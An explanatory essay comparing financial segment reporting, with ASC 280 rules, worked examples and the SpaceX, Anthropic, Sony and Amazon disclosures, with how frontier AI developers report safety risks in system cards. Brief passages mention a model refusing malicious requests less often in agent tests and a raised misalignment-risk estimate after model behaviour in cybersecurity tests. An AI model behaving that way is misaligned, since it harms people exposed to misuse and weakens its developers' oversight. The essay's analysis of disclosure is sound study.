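# Lessons from financial segment reporting for mandatory disclosure of frontier AI risks

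## What is segment reporting, and why compare it with AI safety reporting?

Segment reporting is the part of a listed company's accounts that gives results separately for its main lines of business. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX is a good example of why investors want it. In 2025 SpaceX lost $2,589 million from operations on revenue of $18,674 million. Someone with only those two numbers might take it for a rocket builder that spends more than it earns. The split by business in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its June 2026 stock market listing, gives a very different picture (figures for 2025, in millions of dollars):

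| Segment | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (rockets and launches) | 4,086 | −657 | 3,832 |
| Connectivity (mostly Starlink satellite internet) | 11,387 | +4,423 | 4,178 |
| AI (the Grok models and the social network X) | 3,201 | −6,355 | 12,727 |
| All three | 18,674 | −2,589 | 20,737 |

Most of the revenue came from Starlink, a very profitable internet provider. The AI business, which SpaceX acquired in early 2026 by buying Musk's company xAI, lost more than Starlink made in profit. The Space segment also lost money, largely because it chose to spend $3,004 million developing a new rocket, Starship.

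The mix has since changed a good deal. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026, the AI segment had been renamed "Super Intelligence" and had revenue of $7.56 billion, compared with $5.25 billion for Connectivity. But the $7.56 billion combines revenue from Grok and X with revenue from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, which both compete with Grok, so nobody can tell from the total alone how Grok is doing. The usefulness of a breakdown by business depends on how the segments are defined, and SpaceX's own management defined these.

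The main readers are investors and the analysts who advise them. They use segment figures to forecast cash flows and to check what managers tell them. In CFA Institute's *Segment Disclosures* (2018), a survey of portfolio managers and analysts, 75% of respondents rated the figures very important to their work, but only 13.4% were satisfied with them. Their usual complaint was over-aggregation, which means combining too many businesses into one reported item. The standard argument against giving more detail is that competitors could use it to harm the company, but 67.8% of respondents thought companies overstated that harm. Respondents want more data and don't have to disclose any themselves, so this last figure is better evidence that they want disclosure than that disclosure is harmless, although as shareholders they would bear some of the harm.

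### A short history of the standards

In 1976, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules, issued a segment standard called SFAS 14. It required companies to report by geographic area and by "industry segment". An industry segment was a component selling a product or service, "or a group of related products and services", mainly to outside customers for a profit. This definition is quoted in *Segment Reporting*, a rule in which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adapted its forms to the later standard. The word "related" left companies a lot of room to decide what to group together. Liu, Cheng and Lai (2026) recount in *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* that researchers found companies were lumping too much together under SFAS 14 and that investors got little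 use from the result.

In June 1997, the FASB replaced it with SFAS 131, which instead uses the "management approach", under which external reports follow the divisions and measures that management uses internally. The basic unit became the operating segment, a part of a company whose activities may earn revenue and incur costs, which has its own financial figures, and whose results the "chief operating decision maker" regularly reviews. The chief operating decision maker is the person or group that allocates resources among segments, usually the chief executive. Size tests and conditions on merging segments determine which ones appear separately in the accounts.

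If outsiders must see the business as the chief executive sees it, a company cannot easily invent a flattering set of divisions for them. Reporting this way also costs little, because most of the numbers should already exist in management reports, as the SEC noted. SFAS 131 also required segment figures in quarterly accounts, which American standards had not done before. However, segments became harder to compare. Two companies in the same industries can organise themselves differently and so report segments that do not match, and Liu and colleagues add that a company may rename or regroup its segments with no real change in the business.

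SFAS 131 is now Topic 280 of the FASB's codified rulebook, and accountants call it ASC 280. Most of the world outside the United States uses IFRS 8, which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) issued in November 2006 to bring its rules closer to the American ones. It took effect in January 2009 and replaced IAS 14.

The latest American revision, issued in 2023, requires companies to report the significant expenses of each segment if the chief operating decision maker regularly receives them, and to give that person's title (Posner 2023, *FASB issues final ASU requiring enhanced disclosure of segment expenses*). Investors had told the FASB that such detail would help them challenge managers' explanations. While the change was still a proposal, the FASB's chair called it the board's most significant change to segment reporting since 1997. But it did not change how companies identify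 and combine segments, which is what investors in the 2018 survey had mostly complained about.

### What frontier AI developers publish

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceX, which became one when it bought xAI. The best-known safety document from these companies is the system card, sometimes called a model card. It describes a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, and is usually published the day the model is released.

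Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 is typical of current AI safety reporting. It covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, hacking, responses to harmful requests, and how the model behaves as an agent operating software by itself. It also reports some unflattering results. In one set of agent tests, which Anthropic ran without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

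The card is based on a frontier safety framework, in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with making existing chemical or biological weapons, and the higher CB-2 threshold covers help with making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as past CB-1 but short of CB-2, and released it with expanded safeguards on biology. Anthropic therefore chose the risk categories, ran most of the tests and reported the results.

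An AI developer can also revise the headings it reports under. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a longer document from August that argues for the company's overall risk ratings, has a section on changes to the framework since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Such revisions may be sensible in a field where tests stop being useful within months, but they make it harder to compare one report with the last, much as regrouping segments does in financial reporting.

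Incident reports describe something that went wrong, and they can inform the other documents. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

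System cards now have their own analysts. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through Anthropic's November card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, including the assessment of the model's own welfare, which has no obvious counterpart in financial accounts. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses the reporting rather than the models, including how transparent each card is and how far an outsider could verify it. Accounting researchers have long asked similar questions about segment notes.

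### What candour costs

Disclosure is mandatory when a law or an accounting standard requires it, and voluntary otherwise. In the early 1990s, the Japanese electronics group Sony voluntarily told investors about its film studio's box office share and Academy Award nominations. Once SFAS 131 applied, Sony had to report separate financial results for the studio. American AI developers published system cards voluntarily in 2024, but California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework.

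One reason a company might hold back information is proprietary cost, the loss it suffers when competitors or other adversaries use what it disclosed. Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services, is a typical example. Until 2015, Amazon reported the arm's sales in a North American category called "Other", along with branded credit cards. According to Fortune (2015), an analyst at Technology Business Research estimated that the cloud made up 90% of the category, and analysts at Deutsche Bank put it at $6 billion a year and thought it unprofitable, but nobody outside the executive suite really knew. A rival deciding whether to build data centres would have found the true number valuable. When Amazon announced that it would report the business separately, its finance chief said little more than that the split seemed appropriate. Fortune (2015) noted that securities regulators expect a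 large and distinct business to have its own segment, so it is debatable how voluntary the decision was.

In AI safety reporting, detailed disclosure can help attackers as well as competitors. If a developer explains exactly how its filters catch questions about pathogens, it helps other developers build the same filters and helps attackers get around them. Anthropic published its August report with redactions, and readers cannot easily tell whether a given redaction protects a safeguard or spares the company embarrassment.

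The second reason managers hide segment results is to avoid the embarrassment of exposing poor decisions. This creates an agency cost, which is the loss to owners when managers serve themselves. Sony bought Columbia Pictures in 1989 for $3.4 billion, and by March 1994 the film business had run up net losses of about $967 million. Investors could not see these losses because Sony reported film and its profitable music business as one "entertainment" segment. The SEC found in its order *In the Matter of Sony Corporation and Sumio Sano* (1998) that Sony did this against the stated preference of its outside auditors and its own finance officers in the United States. In November 1994 Sony wrote off $2.7 billion of the purchase price, and its American-traded shares fell by about 6%.

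In its order, the SEC found violations only in Sony's press releases and the narrative part of its reports, which played up hit films and left out the losses. It did not find that merging film with music broke the segment rules. It also made no finding about motive, so the idea that managers wanted to protect a bad acquisition from scrutiny is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Sony settled without admitting or denying anything, and paid a $1 million penalty in a parallel court case.

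Suppose an executive at an AI company approves a model's release before the safeguards are ready, and the model then does badly against one kind of attack. A system card that averages this result with a dozen better ones protects the executive by hiding the bad result from the company's owners and everyone else.

Proprietary cost and agency cost are hard for outsiders to tell apart. Amazon and Sony each reported a business inside a broader category. Analysts who guessed that Amazon's cloud division lost money could not know whether the company was hiding a success or a failure.

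### The comparison and its main difference

In both segment reporting and AI safety reporting, an insider chooses the categories. A chief executive's way of dividing the company determines the segments, and a developer's framework determines which risks get a heading. The same insider holds the data, so outsiders can rarely check whether a reassuring entry combines good and bad results. Candid disclosure also hurts the insider, by helping competitors or attackers or by damaging its reputation. If these conditions lead managers to merge segments, AI developers should be tempted to merge risks. Accounting has decades of evidence on why managers merge segments.

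The two kinds of reporting differ most in whom they serve. Segment reports are for investors, who chose to put money in, can lose no more than they put in, and can sell their shares or pay less for them if the accounts look evasive. The people with most at stake in an AI risk report may be neither customers nor owners. Someone who falls ill because a stranger used a model to make a pathogen never dealt with the developer and could not punish poor disclosure through its share price. Bystanders like this need to know about the worst case more than the average results that are useful to investors. They also may not want everything published, since a full account of a dangerous capability could itself put them at risk.

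### Where the comparison comes from

The idea that AI disclosure should learn from accounting comes mainly from the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, directed by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) reprints one of the project's first essays with a new foreword. The essay starts with the American stock market crash of 1929. After the crash, the accountants' professional body set out "generally accepted accounting principles" by standardising methods that businesses already used. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 then required companies selling shares to the public to register and to report truthfully in a standard format, but left the details to the accountants.

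O'Reilly wanted the same sequence for AI. Regulators would first require developers to disclose the measurements and controls they already use to run their systems. Industry would then develop these into "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", and auditors with privileged access would check compliance. Some disclosures might go only to the auditors. Although O'Reilly does not mention segment reporting, his starting point is close to its management approach, which requires companies to report the information their own managers look at.

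According to the foreword, the project did not get very far at first because it struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology. It turned to technical protocols and the logs that software companies already keep. The technology's newness seems a real weakness in the analogy, because by O'Reilly's account the accountants of the 1930s had centuries of business practice to standardise, whereas AI developers have a few years of it.

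Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, proposed a more direct route through existing securities law. Companies would discuss AI risks in their annual reports and report serious AI incidents as they happen. Private companies raising money on a large scale would lose their exemption from public reporting, and the SEC would define which AI incidents count and prosecute offenders. Their test is materiality, meaning whether an investor would care.

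They complained that the leading AI companies were private, but SpaceX, which now includes xAI, files accounts with the SEC. President Trump was moving to end quarterly reporting when they wrote, and they argued for stronger reporting of events in exchange. The SEC proposed a rule on half-yearly reports in May 2026. In a survey of investment professionals reported by AltsWire, only 32% expected the American companies they invest in to keep reporting quarterly if given the choice.

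Materiality to investors is a workable test that courts and boards already know. But it covers a danger to outsiders only where that danger is likely to hurt the company too, through a lawsuit, a ban or lost sales. Strauss and O'Reilly accept this openly. They say that the story of a runaway superintelligence does not belong in corporate filings, and that the risks worth disclosing come from market competition. Their scheme would leave out much of what a system card contains. Neither essay discusses segment reporting, the part of accounting where the company itself decides what counts as one item.

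## How do segment rules let a company hide a line of business?

ASC 280, the American segment standard, sets out a fixed series of steps. A company identifies its chief operating decision maker, and then the operating segments whose results that person reviews. It may aggregate segments that closely resemble each other. Three size tests, each set at 10%, determine which segments it must report separately, and a further test requires those segments to bring in at least 75% of revenue. The rest go into a category called "all other". Each step calls for judgement by the same managers whose decisions the figures would expose. A company can apply every step correctly and still leave investors unable to see that one of its businesses is failing.

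A company cannot refuse to report a segment on the grounds that rivals would learn from it. The accounting firm EY's guide *Segment reporting* (2026) explains that the FASB left out a "competitive harm" exemption because it worried that companies would overuse it. When some companies made the argument anyway, SEC staff called it troubling. So a company that wants to keep information from competitors has to rely on the steps for deciding which segments to report.

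### Choosing the decision maker and the segments

A company is supposed to name as its chief operating decision maker whoever actually allocates resources and assesses performance, whatever their job title. The choice matters because different people see different reports. Suppose the chief executive receives results for two divisions, while the chief operating officer receives results for eleven product lines and divides the budget among them. The company has two operating segments if it names the chief executive and eleven if it names the chief operating officer. When two people share the work, either choice may be defensible.

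Even a start-up with no sales can be an operating segment if the decision maker regularly reviews its results and separate figures for it exist. Management has a lot of control over both conditions because it designs the internal reports. If the chief executive's monthly report gives a single profit figure for a chatbot and a social network, the company has a fairly good argument that they form one segment.

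This tactic has a limit, because a chief executive who stops receiving a figure to avoid publishing it has to run the business without it. But since the rules refer to results reviewed "regularly", an executive could try asking for an occasional analysis instead of a monthly one. According to EY, SEC staff consider all the information the decision maker sees, and they compare the segment note with earnings calls, company websites and presentations to analysts. An executive who tells analysts how fast one product is growing may have to explain to the SEC why that product is not a segment.

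Many large companies track results both by product and by region. Such a company must report by whichever of the two has managers who answer to the chief operating decision maker for results. If both have such managers, it must report by product. The company therefore has some influence over which breakdown it reports, because it decides how to assign responsibility.

Amazon's cloud business was hidden at this step because Amazon reported cloud sales within North America, treating the cloud as part of a region. The size tests apply only to operating segments, so they did not cover a business that the company had not identified as one, however large it was.

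### Merging businesses that look alike

A company may merge two operating segments, even large ones, if they have similar economic characteristics and merging them fits the standard's aim of helping readers understand the business. The segments must also have similar products or services, production processes, types of customer, distribution methods and, where applicable, regulation.

EY gives the example of a retailer with eight stores, each of which counts as an operating segment. If the stores sell similar goods in similar ways and earn similar margins, the retailer can report them as one segment. If some stores serve much richer neighbourhoods than others, it might not be able to combine them, because the local population affects a store's economics.

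The economic similarity condition leaves the most room for argument. Companies usually support it by showing that the businesses have similar long-term average gross margins. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what the company sells, and ASC 280 sets no maximum difference. Because the comparison is long-term, managers can argue that a business with a poor margin this year will catch up. SEC staff often ask for forecasts as well as past figures, but the same managers produce those forecasts. Gross margin also leaves out overheads, so a business with heavy marketing costs could lose money while matching the gross margin of a profitable one. This may be why SEC staff often ask for operating margins too.

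SEC staff describe the aggregation criteria as a high hurdle and presume that investors would prefer separate figures. Aggregation is also optional, since the standard, reproduced in Deloitte's *3.2 Step 1*, says that a company "need not aggregate similar segments".

### How the size tests can hide a failing business

After any merging, a company must report a segment separately if it meets any one of three thresholds, which PwC's *Excerpt from ASC 280-10-50-12* sets out:

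- Revenue: the segment's revenue, including sales to other segments, is at least 10% of the combined revenue of all operating segments.
- Profit or loss: the company adds up the profits of its profitable segments, adds up the losses of its loss-making segments, and takes the larger total. The segment's own profit or loss, ignoring the sign, is at least 10% of that total.
- Assets: the segment's assets are at least 10% of the combined assets of all operating segments.

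Take an invented company with four operating segments, all of which sell only to outside customers:

| Business | Revenue | Result | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | +120 | 1,200 |
| B | 230 | +30 | 470 |
| C | 90 | +14 | 150 |
| D | 80 | −16 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | +148 | 2,000 |
| 10% threshold | 100 | 16.4 | 200 |

The profit threshold is 16.4, which is 10% of the 164 that A, B and C earned together, because that total is larger than D's loss of 16. A and B pass every test, while C and D fail all of them, although D misses the profit threshold by only 0.4.

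The company must then check that its reportable segments bring in at least 75% of its revenue from outside customers. A and B bring in 83%, so it can stop there and publish this:

| Reported as | Revenue | Result | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | +120 | 1,200 |
| B | 230 | +30 | 470 |
| All other | 170 | −2 | 330 |

"All other" includes C, which earns almost 16% on its sales, a better margin than B's 13%, and D, which loses 20 for every 100 it sells. Most readers would take the category for a few small ventures that roughly break even. If the company could close D at no cost, its profit would rise about 11%, from 148 to 164. Shareholders might well press for that if they knew D's results.

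The aggregation criteria let a company merge large businesses only if they are alike, so the company could hardly have used them to merge C and D, because C is healthy and D is losing money heavily. But small businesses that remain after the tests go into "all other", even if they have nothing in common. The category can hide a business's results only if it contains at least two businesses, since D alone would show up as a loss of 16.

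If A and B had brought in only 60% of revenue, the company would have had to report further segments covering at least another 15%, even if those segments failed all the 10% tests. The 75% test sets the minimum revenue that reported segments must cover, but it does not require the company to start with the segment investors would most like to see.

The thresholds are also relative, so the amount a company can leave out grows with the company. SpaceX had revenue of $18.674 billion in 2025. A business inside it with sales of $1.8 billion would have missed the revenue test, and could have gone into "all other" if it also missed the other two tests. The results of a listed company that used to publish full accounts can also go into "all other" once a much larger company buys it.

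### Who bears the shared costs?

The profit test depends on a number that managers partly determine. SFAS 131 does not define segment profit or segment assets, as the SEC noted when it adapted its forms to the standard. Management reports whatever measures it uses to run the business and reconciles the segment totals to the figures for the whole company.

Most companies have costs that several businesses share, such as a headquarters, a data centre or a research team. Suppose that A and D in the example share an office, and the company shifts 1 of the office's cost from A to D. A's profit rises to 121 and D's loss grows to 17. The profit threshold rises only to 16.5, so D's loss now exceeds it and the company must report D. Whether investors see the failing business therefore depends on where the company assigns a cost equal to 0.1% of its revenue. A manager could hide D without falsifying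 anything, because there are several reasonable ways to split an office's cost.

A company can also leave a cost out of its segments. Suppose 10 of D's costs are for research, and the company decides that this research serves the whole group. D's loss falls from 16 to 6, and "all other" now shows a profit of 8. The company's total profit is still 148, because the 10 appears in the reconciliation as an unallocated corporate cost, but the accounts no longer link that cost to D.

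When a large technology company has an AI research laboratory, leaving the laboratory's cost unallocated may be the most honest choice. If the same model improves a search engine, a cloud service and an advertising system, any formula for dividing its training cost among them will be fairly arbitrary. But leaving the cost unallocated makes each business look more profitable than it would if it paid for the research it relies on.

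SpaceX's 2025 accounts show how much cost allocation can change a segment's results. The results of its three segments add up exactly to the company's operating loss, so it allocated all its operating costs to them. The Space segment lost $657 million after spending $3,004 million on Starship. But SpaceX also intends Starship to launch satellites for Starlink, which belongs to the Connectivity segment. If SpaceX had charged half of that spending to Connectivity, Space would have made a profit of $845 million, and Connectivity's profit would have fallen from $4,423 million to $2,921 million. Both splits seem defensible, but they give quite different impressions of the rocket business.

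Some safeguards limit what a company can hide. If a restructuring charge relates to one segment but management leaves it out of that segment's profit, the SEC expects the company to name the segment in its written discussion of results. When a reorganisation changes a company's reportable segments, the company must normally restate earlier periods on the new basis. Readers can then follow the trend in each new segment, but they may lose the trend in an old segment they were following.

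### What the 2023 amendment added

The FASB's 2023 amendment, ASU 2023-07, covers how much a company must disclose about each segment. EY's *FASB requires public entities to disclose significant segment expenses* (2023) explains that a company must disclose each segment's significant expenses and the amount of "other segment items". Both requirements apply to annual and interim reports. Interim reports must also include all the information about a segment's profit and assets that was previously required only annually.

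In the worked example, business A has revenue of 600 and a profit of 120. Under the old rules, an investor might have learned little about the 480 of costs. If the chief executive regularly receives figures for A's spending on staff (250) and computing (150), the company must now publish both and report the remaining 80 as other segment items. An investor can then see, for example, whether A's profit fell because of higher spending on staff or on computing.

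The amendment does nothing similar for C and D, because they are not reportable segments. RSM's *FASB issues final standard on segment reporting disclosures* confirms that the amendment did not change the size tests. The new requirement also depends on what the decision maker regularly receives, so the contents of an internal report again determine what outsiders see.

The new expense rules came in quickly, applying to financial years beginning after December 15, 2023, and to interim reports a year later, according to BDO's *FASB Updates Segment Reporting Disclosures*. Companies also had to apply the rules to the earlier periods shown in the same accounts, unless this was impracticable, so that readers could compare one year with the next.

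### Companies that say they have only one segment

A company can also say that it has a single reportable segment. To do so, it can aggregate all its operating segments, or argue that its chief operating decision maker runs the company as a whole and does not regularly review the profits of separate parts.

A company's claim that it has only one segment can be true. A young company with one product has nothing to divide. An AI developer might sell the same models through a chat application, a programming tool and an interface for other software companies, and train them all on the same computers, so its chief executive might reasonably look only at the total. But reporting a single segment is also the most complete form of aggregation, since investors get no profit figure for any part of the business.

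Before the amendment, single-segment companies had few segment disclosures to make, so they had no precedent to follow under the new rules, as Stout, a financial advisory firm, points out. They must now provide everything that ASC 280 requires of a company with several segments, including significant expenses. According to IAS Plus, an accounting website run by Deloitte, the SEC also expects a single-segment company that manages itself on a consolidated basis to treat consolidated net income as the measure of segment profit closest to accounting standards. This makes it harder to substitute a more flattering measure, but investors already had consolidated net income from the main accounts, so they gain only the detail on costs.

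Other parts of ASC 280 limit how much a single-segment company can hide. Every listed company must report revenue by product or service, or by group of similar products, unless this is impracticable. It must also report revenue by country where material, and revenue from any customer that provides 10% or more of its total. These rules apply even if the chief operating decision maker never looks at such figures. But they cover only revenue, not profit. In the worked example, a reader might learn that C sold 90 and D sold 80, and still not know which one was losing money.

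### What two AI developers' prospectuses show

SpaceX's prospectus reported AI as a separate segment, so investors could see its losses and capital spending. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, the segment lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and accounted for $7.72 billion of the company's $10.1 billion in capital spending.

Once SpaceX had identified AI as an operating segment, the size tests required the company to report it separately, so the disclosure isn't evidence of unusual openness. In 2025 AI brought in 17% of revenue and accounted for 91% of the combined losses of the two loss-making segments. Space would have failed the profit test, since its loss of $657 million was below the threshold of $701 million, but it qualified easily on revenue. Merging AI with Connectivity would have been very hard to justify, because their operating margins were −199% and +39%,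 according to a blog post on the filing by the investor Tomasz Tunguz.

SpaceX had more discretion over what to include in the segment. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) noted that X and xAI together brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter (now X) once made in a quarter on its own. X's revenue had therefore fallen a lot, but the segment total does not show by how much because it also includes Grok's revenue.

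The segment's revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier. Part of the growth came from acquiring the programming tool Cursor, as Gerut reported, and part from the computing leases. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* put one computing contract with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, a full quarter's payments would be $3.75 billion, about half of the segment's third-quarter revenue. The segment, which SpaceX now calls Super Intelligence, may therefore owe much of its growth to renting computers to a competitor. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), the quarterly filing did not include its AI customers' industries or the amount of revenue from outside the technology sector. If one customer provides 10% or more of SpaceX's revenue for the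 year, SpaceX will have to disclose the amount in its annual accounts, but the accounting standard does not require it to name the customer.

According to the same Morningstar article, SpaceX removed a cost figure from its prospectus before publication. An earlier draft, which the data company PitchBook reviewed, put the cost of building the first two clusters of the Colossus II data centre at $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark. The reason for the deletion is unclear. Rivals could have used the figure to judge SpaceX's costs, and customers could have used it to bargain over the price of a lease. Segment rules do not require companies to disclose building costs per megawatt, so SpaceX was free to leave the figure out.

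Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, instead divides revenue into metered use of its models and subscriptions (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). An amended version in November added figures for the nine months to the end of September. Metered use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in that period, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21%, according to the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

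This split groups revenue by how customers pay rather than by what they buy. A customer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a subscription and then pay for additional use. The two totals therefore do not show how much Anthropic earns from programming, which an investor worried about competition from OpenAI's programming tools would want to know.

Costs raise a similar problem. Anthropic reported $18.8 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the nine months. Sacra cautions that this total includes more than the expense of answering customers' requests, so it does not establish a gross margin. An investor cannot tell from it whether Anthropic loses money because serving customers is expensive or because it is investing heavily in new models. The first would be a much worse sign for the business.

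The 10% rule on major customers does not help much here either. No customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months, but the five largest together provided about 25%. The rule does not require a separate figure for any of the five, even though losing two or three of them would hurt the company.

### Ordinary reasons for combining businesses

Companies can have reasons other than concealment for reporting broad segments. A company could divide its accounts by product, region, legal entity or type of customer, and ASC 280 acknowledges that publishing all of these every time is not feasible. A retailer that reported each store separately would overwhelm readers with figures. Small business lines also have erratic results, and reporting each one separately could lead investors to mistake random variation for meaningful change.

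Shared costs are an even better reason to report products together. When two products use the same staff, computers and research, separate profit figures can be more misleading than a combined one, because they depend mostly on the formula for splitting the costs. This argument is unusually strong for AI developers, since one training run can support everything they sell.

Segment disclosure can also harm a company competitively. EY reports companies' complaints that segment figures weaken their position in negotiations, and that some rivals escape similar disclosure because they are private, foreign or organised differently. A supplier whose customers can see a 40% margin will probably face demands for lower prices. The standard makes no exemption for such harm.

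A company can still report more than the minimum. According to Deloitte's *3.3 Step 2*, it may report a segment that fails every size test if management believes the information would be useful. The standard encourages it to do so if management thinks the segment is material. The company in the worked example could therefore have published D's loss. An investor who sees only "all other" cannot tell whether managers thought D was too small to matter or preferred not to discuss it.

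## When does a company keep quiet although silence looks bad?

If investors assume the worst when a company leaves out a division's results, the company gains nothing by hiding a mediocre result, because investors will treat it as a terrible one. Economists call the full version of this argument unraveling. W. Kip Viscusi published it in 1978 and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, and much of the later theory of voluntary disclosure is about what prevents unraveling.

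### How silence unravels

Smith explains unraveling with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and each student can choose whether to show an employer a transcript. Suppose only students with 3.8 or more do so. The employer will assume that a student who shows nothing has the average grade of the others, 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by showing a transcript. Once they do, the remaining students average only 2.45, so those above 2.45 show theirs too. This continues until everyone except a student with exactly 2.0 has a reason to show a transcript.

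The argument needs four assumptions:

- Disclosure is free.
- The audience can verify what the sender discloses.
- The audience knows that the sender has the information.
- The audience draws the right conclusion from silence.

Without verification, a student with a 2.1 GPA can claim a 3.9 as easily as a student who earned it, so good students cannot set themselves apart and the chain of disclosures never starts. Audits and the threat of lawsuits help make company disclosures credible, although a company can still make a true statement that is too vague to be much use.

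Whether a company keeps quiet depends just as much on how its audience interprets silence. If employers assumed that every student who didn't report a GPA had an average one of 3.0, everyone below that would keep quiet and benefit from it. Professional investors are probably less prone to this mistake than the public. Many of the people a dangerous AI model could harm will never open a system card, so they won't notice what it leaves out.

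### When disclosure has a cost

Suppose a company is worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and disclosing the value costs it c. The cost might be an auditor's fee or sales lost to a competitor. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a threshold, t, separates companies that disclose from those that keep quiet.

A company worth exactly t must be indifferent between the two. If it discloses, it ends up with t − c. If it keeps quiet, investors value it at the average of all the silent companies. Those are worth between 0 and t, so their average is t/2. Therefore:

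t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.1, the lowest 20% of companies keep quiet and investors value each of them at 0.1. A company worth 0.15 would have only 0.05 left after paying to disclose, so it keeps quiet and accepts the valuation of 0.1. Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, uses the same example and points out that nobody discloses once the cost reaches 0.5, because even the best company would then keep no more than the 0.5 that investors pay for an average one.

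This disclosure is wasteful from the companies' point of view. A company that does not yet know its value expects to be worth 0.5. If 80% of companies pay 0.1 to disclose, that expectation falls to 0.42, so they would all be better off if they could promise never to disclose. But the promise is hard to keep, because a company that learns it is worth 0.9 would rather pay to disclose and receive 0.8 than stay silent and receive 0.5.

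The model predicts that companies will disclose more when investors know less. If values ranged from 0 to 2, the threshold would still be 0.2, but only 10% of companies would fall below it and stay quiet. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, generally finds the same effect in a more detailed model, but warns that other, equally sensible models predict the opposite.

### When outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose

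Ronald Dye in 1985, and Jung and Kwon in 1988, dropped a different assumption, that every company has evidence of its own value. Disclosure is free in their models, but a company without evidence cannot prove that it has none. A company with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pretend to have no evidence.

Take 100 companies with values between 0 and 1, of which half have evidence. The 50 without evidence keep quiet because they have no choice, and are worth 0.5 on average. Of the 50 with evidence, those worth less than some threshold t also keep quiet. There are 50t of these, worth t/2 on average. Investors value a silent company at the average of the two groups:

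(50 × 0.5 + 50t × t/2) / (50 + 50t) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t)

A company worth exactly t is indifferent between disclosing and keeping quiet when this average equals t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A company with evidence that it is worth nothing can therefore get a valuation of about 0.41 by keeping quiet.

The same calculation for other proportions shows how much depends on the audience's doubt:

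| Companies that have evidence | Share of these that hide it | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 29% |
| 90% | 24% | 68% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | – |

Even a 1% chance of innocent silence lets some companies hide bad news. However, a reader should be much more suspicious of a silent company when that chance is 1% than when it is 50%.

Smith thinks this model suits drug trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders can't predict. It suits segment results less well, because managers clearly have those figures and disclosure costs are the more likely reason for omitting them. AI safety tests seem closer to drug trials, because when a system card gives no result for a risk, outsiders often can't tell whether the developer tested for it.

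A company can also choose how much to find out. In the 50% example, an untested company gets 0.41. If it tests itself in secret, it can publish any result above 0.41 and withhold the rest, which gives it 0.59 on average. It will therefore run a secret test if the test costs less than the gain of about 0.17.

Now suppose outsiders can see whether the company ran a test. If it didn't, they have no reason to suspect it of hiding anything, so they value it at 0.5. If it did, silence would look bad, so it would have to publish whatever it found. That also gives it 0.5 on average, but minus the cost of the test, so it would rather not test. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds the same effect more generally: making the search for evidence visible helps a sender commit to searching less, which harms the audience. The paper allows that visibility might still help when a sender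 can hide evidence.

### When a competitor is also listening

In the models so far, a company wants everyone to think as highly of it as possible. But segment reports reach both investors, who will pay more for a profitable business, and competitors, who will want to take its customers.

Alfred Wagenhofer modelled this problem in 1990, and Suijs restates the model. Disclosure itself is free, but a rival will take some damaging action, such as entering the market, if it thinks the business is worth at least a certain amount. Suppose the rival enters if it thinks the business is worth 0.7 or more, and that entry costs the company 0.5. With these invented numbers, the following pattern is stable:

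| Value of the business | What the company does | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Keeps quiet | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Discloses | Its full value |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Keeps quiet | 0.4 |
| Above 0.9 | Discloses, and the rival enters | 0.4 to 0.5 |

The silent businesses are worth 0.4 on average, so the rival stays away from them. A business worth 0.8 would have only 0.3 left if it disclosed and the rival entered. Silence protects it only because poor businesses keep quiet too. If only good businesses kept quiet, the rival would enter when it saw silence.

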